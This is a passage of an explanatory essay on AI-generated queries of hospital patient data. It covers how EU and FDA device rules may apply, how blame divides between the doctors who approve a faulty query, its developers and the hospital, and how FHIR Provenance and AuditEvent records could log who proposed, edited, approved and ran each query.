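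A figure for one patient's treatment is most likely to fall under both rules. European law generally treats software that informs treatment decisions as a device that needs an outside body's assessment, which makes an AI system high-risk. In the United States, the figure may fail the second criterion as well as the fourth. The FDA expects information from outside the patient's own record to be independently verified, as published studies are, and nobody has verified a percentage that a new query has just produced. The guidance gives a similar example of a tool that estimates the risk of death after a lung transplant. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against the tool if it uses published evidence, but does intend to enforce them if it uses data sources that are not well accepted for that purpose.

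Both rules depend heavily on the use the maker intends. A doctor who uses a figure from a planning tool in a consultation does not usually turn the tool into a medical device. The doctor would answer for that use under ordinary professional standards, and the hospital might too if it knew about the practice and allowed it. The use with the most direct risk to a patient could therefore fall outside both rules.

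### Judgement or blame

These rules do not settle who is at fault when an approved query is wrong. One view is that confirmation leaves the decision with the person most competent to make it. Harrold argues this for query tools, describing expert confirmation as a safety mechanism that, like a pilot's checklist, makes people stop and think before they accept a plausible answer. Only the general practitioner knows whether "new hypertension diagnoses" should include patient D. Doctors also already answer for prescriptions that they sign but someone else prepared.

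Harrold cites two results in support. In one study, experts' corrections to generated SQL improved its semantic correctness by 28.4%, which is good evidence that experts can improve queries when correcting them is their task. In another, covering six systematic reviews, a model's output checked by a reviewer was 91.0% accurate, compared with 89.0% for people working without a model. This is little evidence that checking helps, because the model's output may have been just as accurate before review.

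The opposing view is that confirmation moves the blame to someone who had no realistic chance of finding the error. The best-known version of this argument is *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology, even if that person had little control over what it did.

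Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make a related criticism of the European rules in *Automation bias in the AI Act*. The Act divides responsibility for over-reliance unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. For a query tool, the context would include how many approvals a hospital expects from one doctor in an hour, which the tool's maker does not control.

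The two sides agree on more than it seems. Harrold admits that a hospital may have no qualified reviewer left, and suggests that a less experienced analyst could then compare the query with approved ones and store it as "provisional" until an expert reviews it. The label would also be fairer to the analyst, whose approval would not count as an expert's.

A reasonable test is whether the reviewer could have found the error with the screen and the time they were given. If the screen showed "PERT: pertuzumab, a breast cancer drug" and the pharmacist approved it, the pharmacist bears much of the responsibility. If it showed only "patients prescribed PERT", the developers do. If the reviewer was a budget manager who could not have known the abbreviation, the hospital chose the wrong reviewer. If the software wrote a new query after approval, the person who approved the old one did nothing wrong.

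Hospitals could make this division clearer by asking doctors to confirm "These are the patients I meant" rather than "This query is correct", since few doctors could honestly agree to the second statement. The wording would not bind a court, but it would at least stop the hospital from treating a clinical judgement as a guarantee that the code is correct.

### A record that someone can examine later

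Nobody can apply that test months afterwards without knowing what the reviewer saw. A useful record would hold at least the following:

| Item | What it lets an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Original question | Whether the query left something out or added something |
| Model and its version | Which other queries the same model wrote |
| Model's proposal, with its code lists | Whether the error came from the model |
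| Reviewer's edits | Whether the reviewer introduced or removed the error |
| Approver and time | Who approved it, and in what role |
| Code that ran | Whether it matched what the person approved |
| Version of the data | Whether the same code still gives the same answer |

The log should also include the screen as the reviewer saw it, with any warnings. A log with the doctor's name but not the screen would make the doctor easy to blame and hard to defend. The hospital has to store the query or code the model proposed, because the same model may write something different next time, or its maker may have withdrawn it.

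Hospitals already have a standard format that could hold most of this. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), from the standards body HL7, defines typed records called resources, such as Patient and Practitioner. Ye and colleagues note that health systems attach machine-readable provenance to data they convert into FHIR or OMOP, so that others can audit where it came from. The same approach works for a query, using two FHIR resources. Provenance describes how something came to exist and who was involved, and AuditEvent records events such as a login or a search.

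Suppose the model first proposes counting patients with any hypertension diagnosis in the past 12 months, and the general practitioner changes this to a first diagnosis. The hospital could store both versions as Library resources, a type that can hold code, and link them with a Provenance resource like this:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [{"reference": "Library/hypertension-query-v2"}],
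  "recorded": "2026-06-30T14:02:10Z",
  "agent": [
    {"type": {"text": "author"},
     "who": {"reference": "Device/query-model-4.1"}},
    {"type": {"text": "verifier"},
     "who": {"reference": "Practitioner/gp-17"}}
  ],
  "entity": [
    {"role": "revision",
     "what": {"reference": "Library/hypertension-query-v1"}}
  ]
}
```

In a FHIR Provenance record, the target is the approved query. The agents are the model, which FHIR can represent as a device with a version number, and the doctor who checked its work. The entity is the model's first proposal, labeled "revision" to show that the approved query is a revised version of it. The record also has a field for a digital signature.

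When the query runs, the database's own software can write an AuditEvent with the time, the account that ran it, the outcome and the full text of the query. It is best if separate software writes the approval record and the AuditEvent, so that an investigator can compare the approved text with the text that ran. FHIR has no dedicated field for the version of the data, so the hospital would have to choose where to record it. The hospital would also need to keep old versions of the data, or a change history from which to rebuild them. OMOP databases do not produce FHIR resources by themselves, so someone would have to build software to do this.

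With a complete record, an investigator can show which account approved which text, that the same text ran, and that rerunning it on the same data gives the same count. A valid signature also shows that nobody has altered the text since it was signed. But the investigator can't tell from the record whether the account's owner was at the keyboard or understood the query. Approving 163 codes in four seconds strongly suggests that nobody read them, but a longer time, such as four minutes, is only weak evidence that somebody did. The count may also be wrong for reasons outside the record, such as diagnoses that no doctor ever coded.

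A practice that withdraws a faulty query can use the links between resources to find copies of that query, even when nobody is trying to assign blame.
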